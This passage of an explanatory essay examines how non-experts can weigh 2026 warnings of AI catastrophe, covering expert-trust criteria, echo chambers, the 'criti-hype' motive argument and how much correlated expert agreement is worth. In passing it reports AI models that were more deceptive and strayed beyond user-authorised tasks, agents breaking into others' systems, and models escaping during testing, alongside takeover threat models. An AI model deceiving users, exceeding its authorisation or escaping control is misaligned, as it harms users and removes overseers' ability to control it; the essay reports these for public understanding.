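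Goldman thought an expert's **track record** might be the best evidence. A novice who cannot answer a field's questions seems unable to tell whether an expert's answers are right, but Goldman pointed out that some claims become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and can then vouch for other experts.

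Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Novices often lack this evidence, and he gave no rule for combining the five sources when they conflict.

### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson was more confident. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she set out criteria that she thought would let anyone with a high-school education and web access judge whom to trust on many scientific questions.

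She ranked expertise in eight steps. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by science graduates and then scientists from other fields. Researchers who publish regularly in the field are near the top. Above them are those whose work their colleagues build on and those who lead the field and win its major prizes. To judge honesty, she told readers to look for conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents. She also wanted evidence that experts answer to other experts. She counted it against scientists if they avoided peer review, went to the press before making their case to colleagues, or kept repeating a claim after someone had refuted it.

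Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgement until the people who pass these tests overwhelmingly agree, and then to accept what they say, even if a handful of scientists dissent.

She tested her criteria on climate change in April 2010, starting from Wikipedia's article on global warming and following its links. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. 32 national science academies also endorsed the theory. A rival petition had more than 31,000 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. When critics attacked a well-known reconstruction of past temperatures, the National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the main result. A reader who doesn't understand the statistics can still notice that one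 of the reconstruction's authors published corrected work, while some critics continued to allege fraud as if nothing had happened.

AI is a much harder case because experts on Anderson's top step disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has long dismissed such fears.

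It is also unclear which field's experts to rank. Machine-learning researchers know how developers train models, but whether a hostile AI could kill everyone also depends on biology, warfare and the resilience of power grids and food supplies. Josh Marshall, a political journalist, argued in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the areas it is supposed to come from. Computer security expertise is also relevant, since AI agents recently broke into other people's systems. Peter Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that security experts thought the right response to these incidents was tighter oversight, not panic. But knowing how to contain today's agents may be a poor guide to containing systems far more capable than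 people.

The test of accountability doesn't help a non-specialist choose between the two sides either. Much of the evidence concerns unreleased models, which outside researchers cannot examine. Coxon and Hubinger made their case on X, and many of their critics replied in newsletters and on television, so Anderson's rule against going to the press first would count against nearly all of these people.

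Anderson's own example also suggests that outsiders will have trouble judging a debate. In it, someone who denies evolution claims that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists the fossils that link land mammals to whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Any listener can see that this is no answer. But Anderson conceded that if the denier had replied, falsely, that two of those animals were reptiles, a layperson could not have faulted the form of the reply. In a dispute over AI, where both sides are fluent, most bad answers will be wrong in content rather than form.

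Anderson's advice to suspend judgement until there is a consensus seems to fit AI, but a government that suspends judgement about AI must still decide whether to regulate it. Another philosopher, Michael Fuerstein, objected that on some subjects, such as supply-side economics, a web search turns up only confusing terminology and no clear report of what experts think. Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide one. Anyone writing an honest report on AI catastrophe would have to begin by saying that the experts are divided.

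In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Moti Mizrahi cited evidence that experts making judgements under uncertainty have much the same biases as novices and are not significantly more likely to be right. If that applies to forecasts of human extinction, the credentials on either side should count for little. AI researchers could still know more than outsiders about what existing models do.

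### Echo chambers

Anderson's method requires people to give a source a chance to earn their trust. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) explained how a group can keep its members from doing this. Nguyen distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, terms that *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes researchers have used loosely. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side, perhaps only because their friends never mention it. In an echo chamber, they may hear it often, but the group has taught them in advance not to trust outsiders.

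New information can break up a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose a group tells its members that AI companies stage every warning to attract investors, and that these companies pay any researcher who supports one. When Hubinger then supports Coxon, the members see what the group told them to expect. They think Hubinger would have written the same post whether or not the danger was real, so in Goldman's terms they give it a likelihood ratio of 1. The group's prediction has also come true, which gives them a reason to trust it more. The same thing can happen in a group that believes AI will certainly kill everyone and has taught its members that any expert who disagrees is in denial or paid by the industry.

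Nguyen did not think people in echo chambers were necessarily stupid or lazy. Everyone has to trust somebody, as Hardwig had argued, and a person who grew up in an echo chamber may reason carefully from what the people they trust have said. Sending them more studies won't help until they have some reason to trust the people who wrote them. Nguyen thought that to escape, they might have to set aside their existing beliefs and start again.

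A person can distrust AI companies without being in an echo chamber. Marshall noticed on 10 September that left-leaning critics of AI were dismissing Coxon "reflexively", and thought this suited their assumptions too well. He shared much of their suspicion, but he kept reading, which someone in an echo chamber would have had no reason to do, and concluded that the warnings contained something worth taking seriously.

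### Doing your own research

People who distrust experts often advise others to do their own research. Hardwig opposed this, and thought that a patient whose doctors disagree should not even "read up" on the illness and then make a diagnosis. Neil Levy largely agreed. In *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), he argued that laypeople who investigate an expert subject to find out the truth are more likely to lose knowledge than to gain it. But he thought such research can help people understand a subject, and recommended that they explore without expecting to confirm or overturn the experts' view.

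*Do Your Own Research* (2022), by Nathan Ballantyne, Jared Celniker and David Dunning, draws on psychology and philosophy to examine the slogan. One danger of following it is that beginners cannot tell how much they have missed. In *Overconfidence among Beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and Dunning had volunteers learn to diagnose imaginary "zombie diseases" from their symptoms. The volunteers were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence was well above their accuracy. In five experiments reported in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially if the search engine gave them low-quality results.

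These are good reasons for an outsider not to announce a probability of AI catastrophe after reading a few essays on alignment, but weaker reasons not to look into AI at all. Levy's advice to accept expert testimony works best when experts broadly agree, and on AI catastrophe it leaves open which experts to believe. The Cumbrian farmers would also have been worse off if they had ignored what they knew about sheep.

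Without training in machine learning, a non-specialist can find out who employs an expert, what the expert predicted five years ago and whether the expert has answered critics. Goldman and Anderson both recommend doing this. Reading the arguments also helps a non-specialist learn what each side claims, which headlines often get wrong. Doing one's own research becomes riskier when it involves judging technical questions, such as whether a training method will give a model the goals its developers intended.

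### Coxon and Hubinger against Marcus

Coxon repeated his warning on Anderson Cooper's television programme. Gary Marcus replied on 10 September that neither Cooper nor his viewers needed to worry about extinction by 2030 (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Marcus is a prominent critic of the AI industry and thinks AI is already doing harm.

Marcus began by defending Coxon. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) had called Coxon "this random guy", and others had described him as an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Marcus pointed out that Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. He then separated what Coxon could testify to from speculation. Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but Marcus saw less reason to believe that those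 people understand how the world works outside their technical specialty. He thought they knew nothing about war, although they were in effect predicting one between humans and machines.

The same distinction helps with Hubinger's post. He can testify that he and his colleagues sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. He can also testify that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that admission supports the power-seeking argument's premise that developers cannot set an AI system's goals exactly. His estimate of "more than 10%" is speculation in Marcus's sense. The rapid-gains argument is harder to divide this way. Insiders can see how much of their company's research AI already does, but they have to guess whether the gains will continue.

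The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually but doubts that machines will try to take over "anytime soon". Hubinger's figure covers a decade, so he could agree that humanity will probably survive to 2030 without contradicting himself. They differ over whether the danger is large enough to worry about now. Axios noted that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane.

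Marcus has a limited advantage on Goldman's first source, the arguments. He identified a step that any listener can see is necessary. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last human. He wrote that he had never seen anyone on the other side, including Coxon, address this with sophistication. But Marcus had to presume that Coxon's argument resembled the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had reviewed a year earlier. Refuting that book would not show whether he or Coxon handles objections better, because Coxon didn't write it. The step also matters less for AI catastrophe in the broader sense, because people could permanently lose control of AI without dying out.

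A written exchange would give outsiders more to judge. In October the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, saying such debates were confrontational and did not help people find the truth, and published a list of arguments instead. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed with him about debates and replied in writing. Readers of both texts can check which objections each man answered, and neither man gains an advantage by thinking quickly.

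Hubinger's post is good evidence for Coxon's claim that Anthropic's researchers are really afraid, because one of their leaders would have been unlikely to announce this if it were false. The post is weaker evidence for Coxon's other claim, that the researchers are right, because people who work together share arguments and may share mistakes. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) had gathered warnings from nine AI experts by 10 September, but an outsider can learn little from that number without knowing how independently each expert formed their opinion.

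Who has the best credentials depends on the question. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Improve the News' *Gary Marcus* describes Marcus as an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science who founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. Hubinger is the best qualified of the three on alignment. None of them is an expert on war, so Marcus's objection to Coxon also weakens his own authority on whether humanity would survive one.

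All three have interests that a suspicious listener could point to. Hubinger works for a company that was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw his post as a blunder or fear marketing. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares but kept some in OpenAI. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. He also argued that a decade of talk about doom had made the AI companies richer and more powerful, which could be true even if everyone who warned of it was sincere.

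Marcus has the longest public record of the three, so anyone can compare his older claims with what has happened since. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that researchers should stop focusing on language models like GPT-3 and that the models' toxicity problem was "never going to be solved". In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the one-sentence statement on extinction that many industry leaders signed, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Coxon was almost unknown before September, so outsiders have very little to check. Hubinger's forecast will be hard to score even in 2036, because nobody will be left to score it if the worst happens, and a safe decade would still be consistent with "more than 10%".

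## Whether the warnings serve those who give them

An outsider doesn't need to understand machine learning to ask who gains from a warning about it. Many of those who dismissed Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei in September 2026 had concluded that the AI companies gain from such warnings. The best-known form of their argument is called criti-hype.

### The criti-hype argument

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel's essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, was mainly about academics and journalists. He complained that they believed companies' boasts that a technology would change everything, and only replaced the good outcome with a terrible one. For example,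 someone who warned that social media could steer people's minds was repeating what the platforms told advertisers.

In 2026 critics turned the word on people inside the AI companies, who have more to gain than a professor does. In steps, their argument is:

1. AI companies profit when people think their technology is extremely powerful.
2. A warning that the technology could kill everyone makes it seem extremely powerful.
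3. The companies and their staff would therefore give such warnings whether or not the danger was real.
4. So the warnings are no evidence of danger.

Seymour had written on X that talk of AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game, as Leigh Phillips reports in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Seymour was more careful in his own article, where he did not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believed what they said. He argued that the fear had still served the industry. Its founders said that AI might destroy humanity and that conscientious people therefore had to build it before reckless ones did, so the risk became a reason to start companies and invest in them. He also thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. If he is right, the power-seeking argument would fail no matter who makes it.

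The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx put more weight on publicity, arguing in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster get the companies into the news and impress investors. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends. For example, an office manager who hears that AI could wipe out civilisation may conclude that it is capable enough to handle the email.

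Serazio accepts the premises about profit and power but allows that the risks may be real. Phillips, who like Seymour writes from the left, takes the same position and found the suspicion understandable after the expensive hype over cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) described being unable to tell whether each new catastrophe was real or a sign that "an IPO lurks around the corner". That uncertainty is justified if the companies would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real.

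### Whether alarm sells AI

The premise about profit is easy to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors will pay those prices only for a technology they expect to change the world. Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's sale, which fits the theory badly, although he may have had reasons other than the safety work he mentioned.

It is less clear that talk of extinction helps AI companies. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport imagined Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He meant to show how absurd the AI companies sound. But the comparison also counts against the idea that the warnings are advertising, because no carmaker would expect such a report to sell trucks.

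Serazio's own research supports the same conclusion. His study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. So when AI companies pay to address the public, they seem to promise help with a small business. A defender of the criti-hype argument could answer that the companies direct the alarm at investors rather than at the customers who see the commercials. If so, Nvidia and Meta should sound the alarm too, since they also want investors to believe in very powerful AI. Instead, Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls the risks overblown, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

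The argument that warnings about AI serve those who give them is more convincing when a company markets itself as careful. Anthropic has long had a reputation for caution, and frightening people about AI in general may make its own models look like the safe choice. Companies that sell burglar alarms and antivirus software have a similar reason to talk about burglars and viruses.

Industries whose products cause harm have usually denied it. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers, saying they believed their products did not injure health. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared the company's private and public statements. About 80% of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people. Of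 the company's paid editorials in newspapers, 12% acknowledged this and 81% expressed doubt.

Tobacco and oil companies lied by playing down the dangers of their products. That history makes many people suspicious when AI companies warn of catastrophe, but it gives more reason to suspect the companies' reassurances. It doesn't prove that the warnings are honest.

### Rivals, donors and China

A company can also profit from a warning if it leads to a law that protects the company from competitors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, made this charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using an analogy from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it gave them the Sunday trade. Andreessen thought that some people who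 warned about AI were sincere, like the Baptists, but that the chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source models were like the bootleggers and tended to get their way.

David Sacks was more specific about what the bootleggers wanted. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. Under such a process, a company whose model did harm might be able to argue that the government had approved it as safe. By 16 September he had gone further, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

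Sacks had been suspicious of Anthropic before anyone resigned. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) covers a July podcast in which he objected to treating Chinese open-source models as stolen goods. He thought the label would help Anthropic and hurt the American start-ups that build on those models.

The charge of self-interest fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. He wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that allegedly train their models on the output of American ones. Both measures would weaken competitors and place little burden on Anthropic. But the embedded evaluators he proposed would inspect Anthropic first. An outsider who suspects Amodei of seeking protection from competition can therefore oppose one part of the plan and support another without judging his motives.

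Even a law that suits the market leader can address a real danger. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, supported the 2009 act that put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration. Competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising would make it harder for anyone to catch up with the leading brand. The act may have protected Marlboro's lead, but it also regulated a product that causes lung cancer.

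AI safety organisations sell nothing, but critics object to how they are funded. Andreessen wrote that professional AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". Many of the organisations depend on a few donors. The largest has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds safety research too.

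Donors can have this effect without bribing anyone, by funding people who already agree with them. A dozen organisations may then express the judgement of two or three rich people about whom to fund. The number of organisations that warn about AI is therefore poor evidence. A better sign is whether they publish results that don't suit them. In 2025 METR, the evaluator whose independence Sacks questioned, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and reported that AI tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but at the time the finding was unhelpful to anyone who wanted to argue that AI would soon speed up its own development.

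An editorial in China's state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry's spokesman was a little milder, criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

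The newspaper could find a motive in Amodei's own writing, since he had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. But it also saw danger in AI, and argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of the technology. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on preventing AI security risks. Trump objected to the other half of the same plan, the slowdown, because he thought it would let China win.

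Some people stopped caring about the motives behind the warnings once they saw how the American and Chinese governments reacted. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that he had leaned towards thinking the calls for a slowdown were "purely performative", but then decided that it almost didn't matter because neither country was going to slow down.

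### How a suspected motive changes the numbers

A bad enough motive for saying something can make the statement worthless as evidence, even though it doesn't make the statement false. This is the whole of the criti-hype argument. Likelihood ratios show how bad the motive has to be.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. Hearing a warning multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. If the speaker was equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. If the speaker was three times as likely to give it if the danger is real, the odds become 3 to 9, which is 25%.

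The listener's view of the speaker's motive largely determines the ratio. Imagine that an insider with nothing to gain would warn the public with a probability of 80% if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. Let *m* be the probability, in the listener's opinion, that this particular insider would give the warning whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio is then

(*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.8) / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.1)

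and a listener who started at 10% ends up here:

| Chance that the speaker would warn regardless | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 47% |
| 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

The 80% and 10% are invented, and other figures would give other results, but the pattern holds for any insider who is more likely to warn about a real danger than an imaginary one. A warning gives the listener no evidence only if the listener is certain that the speaker would have given it anyway. Most suspicious people are not that certain, and someone who thinks there is an even chance that Amodei is just selling shares should still be somewhat more worried after hearing him.

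Sincere people, as well as liars, might warn of catastrophe even if AI were harmless. Someone might do so because they have believed for fifteen years that AI will kill everyone, and all their friends believe it too. This is why Seymour can call Coxon and Hubinger sincere and still give their warnings no weight. Coxon insists that his posts were not a marketing stunt, but a listener who believes him has ruled out only one of the reasons he might have had for posting them if AI were safe.

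A warning can even be evidence of safety. Suppose a company whose models had stopped improving would talk about superintelligence to keep investors interested. It would then be more likely to warn if the danger were *not* real. If it were twice as likely, a listener who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should lower it to about 5%. Critics who think the industry is bluffing sometimes seem to have this in mind, but they need some evidence that the models have stalled, which the motive alone doesn't provide.

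The same discount applies to people who say there is nothing to fear, because they can have a financial interest too. Huang sells the chips, and Sacks and Andreessen are investors. If an insider must either warn or reassure the public, and has a 50% chance of reassuring it no matter what, then on the figures above their reassurance should lower a 10% estimate only to about 7%.

### What the warnings cost

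A speaker can lower the listener's estimate of *m* by giving a warning against their own interest, one that makes them lose money, position or reputation. People who are only advertising will not usually give up much to do it. The relevant loss is the one the speaker expected when giving the warning.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which was a real cost, though he kept his OpenAI shares and gained a huge audience. Mills pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had done so after years of work and had presumably kept their shares. Coxon's forfeited shares make Sacks's theory that someone orchestrated the resignation less likely, because that would have required a person willing to make up his loss in secret.

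When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed OpenAI's threat to take the shares, the company dropped it, and he kept them. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity because he made it before he knew he would keep them.

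Hubinger kept his job. Seymour described Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned, and if Anthropic did approve it, writing it may have done him no harm. But the part about having no plan for aligning a superintelligence seems harder to explain as serving Anthropic, because a company that wanted to look both powerful and careful could have had him say that the danger was great and that Anthropic was well on the way to solving it.

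In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the 29th, the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories warned of a real risk that using AI to automate AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results, which is the rapid-gains argument. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately, but they did not promise to slow anything down themselves.

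Most of the signers risked little by signing. Amodei signed, so an Anthropic employee who did the same was publicly agreeing with their boss. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed too, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Signing may have been more awkward for Meta employees, given Zuckerberg's later opposition to a coordinated slowdown, but in July they could not have been sure he would oppose one. Because the signers came from competing companies, it is hard to believe that one company was using the statement to hold back the others. The leading companies as a group might still welcome rules that keep newcomers out.

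Withholding a product costs a company more than signing a statement. In late September OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI lost some revenue and some ground to its competitors, but not for long. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) covers the November release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

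However, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI might have held it back to avoid angry customers and lawsuits even if nobody there worried about extinction. The decision is therefore strong evidence that the model misbehaved, which supports the premise that developers cannot set an AI system's goals exactly. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a model would ever take power.

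The warnings have since become a legal risk to the companies whose leaders give them. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Few of those leaders can have expected this risk when they gave their warnings years earlier, so it should not count in favour of those warnings. But any executive who repeats the claim now gives the plaintiffs evidence, so an outsider can reasonably take new warnings a little more seriously than old ones.

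Some of the most useful statements were admissions rather than warnings. Phillips notes that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, admitted that its models had escaped during testing. Marx sees such stories as good publicity. That could explain Anthropic's admission, but it is a strained explanation of Meta's, because Meta's chief executive was arguing against a slowdown and had no use for a frightening story about his own models.

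### How listeners treat a speaker's motives

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people notice when a speaker has something to lose. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview about the power of the courts. Some thought the speaker was a convicted criminal, and others thought he was a prosecutor. When the criminal argued for weaker courts, the students' opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued against his own interest, for stronger courts and harsher sentences, he changed minds about as much as the prosecutor did.

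In *Causal Inferences about Communicators* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied why speakers are more persuasive when they take a position their audience didn't expect. Participants read a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. The researchers varied what participants knew beforehand about the candidate's background and the audience for the speech. Participants found the speech more persuasive when they had expected the candidate to side with business.

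The researchers distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a one-sided view of the facts because of their background, while a speaker with a *reporting bias* knows better but says what the audience wants to hear. Participants who suspected the candidate of pleasing the crowd thought him insincere, while those who put his views down to his background thought him biased but not dishonest. Coxon's lost shares are a reason not to suspect reporting bias, but listeners can still suspect that someone who has spent three years among frightened colleagues has a one-sided view.

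Listeners can also react strongly to a motive even when nobody has shown that it affected anything. In *The Effect of Ad Hominem Attacks on the Evaluation of Claims Promoted by Scientists* (2018), Ralph Barnes and colleagues gave 439 students and 199 other adults a series of scientific claims, each followed by a criticism. An alleged conflict of interest damaged belief in a claim about as much as an alleged flaw in the research or an accusation of outright fraud. A critic who points to Anthropic's share sale, which takes much less work than finding a mistake in its evidence, can therefore expect to do about as much damage.

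People trained to assess evidence do this too. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of made-up drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in who had paid for it. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. Some discount is sensible, given the record of industry-funded research, but the doctors applied it to the best-designed trials as well as the worst, even though good design is meant to limit how much a sponsor can bias the results.

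In other settings people discount self-interested advice too little. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar close up, and in some groups the adviser earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers' suggestions averaged about $20 when they did not disclose the incentive and about $24 when they had to, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected the guessers to discount their advice. The guessers did not discount it enough, and their own guesses rose by more than a dollar. An AI executive who begins an essay by admitting to a financial interest has not made the rest of it more reliable, and a reader reassured by the admission may end up further from the truth.

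## Whether experts agree, and whether agreement persuades

A listener who cannot judge one speaker's motives may look for other people who say the same thing. So far, 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement on the risks of automating AI research. As Goldman showed, someone who believes whatever a leader believes adds no evidence by agreeing. Few of the signers can be such followers, but many have learned from the same colleagues and read the same essays, so their opinions aren't fully independent. Statisticians can estimate how much evidence such a group's agreement provides.

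### How many independent opinions a crowd is worth

Suppose that *n* equally reliable experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and each is wrong by some amount. If their errors are independent, some will guess too high and others too low, and averaging the guesses cancels much of the error. If they have all absorbed the same mistaken idea, averaging cannot remove it. Let *r* be the average correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all *n* estimates is then as accurate as the average of

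*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely errors spread. If a single expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated estimates has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent estimates has an error variance of *v*/*k*. The two are equal when *k* is the number given by the formula.

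If the judgments of 1,000 experts have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they are worth about 5 independent judgments, because 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2) is about 5. The table shows how much a small correlation reduces the number of independent judgments a large group is worth.

| Average correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
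| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The result never exceeds 1/*r*, no matter how many experts there are. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler concluded from this that anyone who pays for expert advice is better off finding a different kind of expert after the first few of one kind.

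Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated, but experts can agree without making the same errors. Climate scientists agree that the planet is warming partly because thermometers, satellites and ice cores all show it, and a fault in one of these would not affect the others. Nobody can calculate how correlated experts' errors about AI catastrophe are, because that would require knowing the right answer. An outsider can only look for things that might lead many experts to make the same mistake.

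The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* have several such things in common. They work for a small number of companies, and many have moved between them. For example, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, who all signed, have worked at OpenAI, where Pachocki is still chief scientist. If the correlation between any two signers' errors is 0.2, their 1,386 signatures provide about as much evidence as five independent opinions, and the 215 people who joined after an earlier count of 1,171 added almost no evidence. Ten people from an unrelated background, with the same correlation among themselves, would add as much evidence as 3.6 independent opinions.

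The signatories' reports that AI is close to automating AI research are probably less correlated than their views on whether people could still control the results. Employees of rival companies have seen different unreleased models, so their reports rest partly on separate observations. Their views on control depend on arguments that circulate freely among them.

The same discount applies to agreement among sceptics. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an AI safety event that October, reports that academics there disliked speculating about the future. The paper traces this to the "AI winters", periods when AI researchers had a bad reputation because they had promised far more than they could deliver. The field responded by rewarding rigorous results and discouraging predictions. That may have been a good lesson, but a thousand professors who learned it together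 provide less evidence against a forecast than a thousand who came to doubt it independently. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.2, their agreement counts for about as much as that of five independent professors.

Chatbots can agree with one another without having reached their answers independently. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 human researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys of experts, and warns that they may convey a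 consensus that doesn't exist among humans. An outsider who consults several chatbots may therefore be getting the same opinion each time.

### The 5% survey

The human answers came from the most quoted survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the replies of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The survey is now three years old, and opinion may have changed a lot since then.

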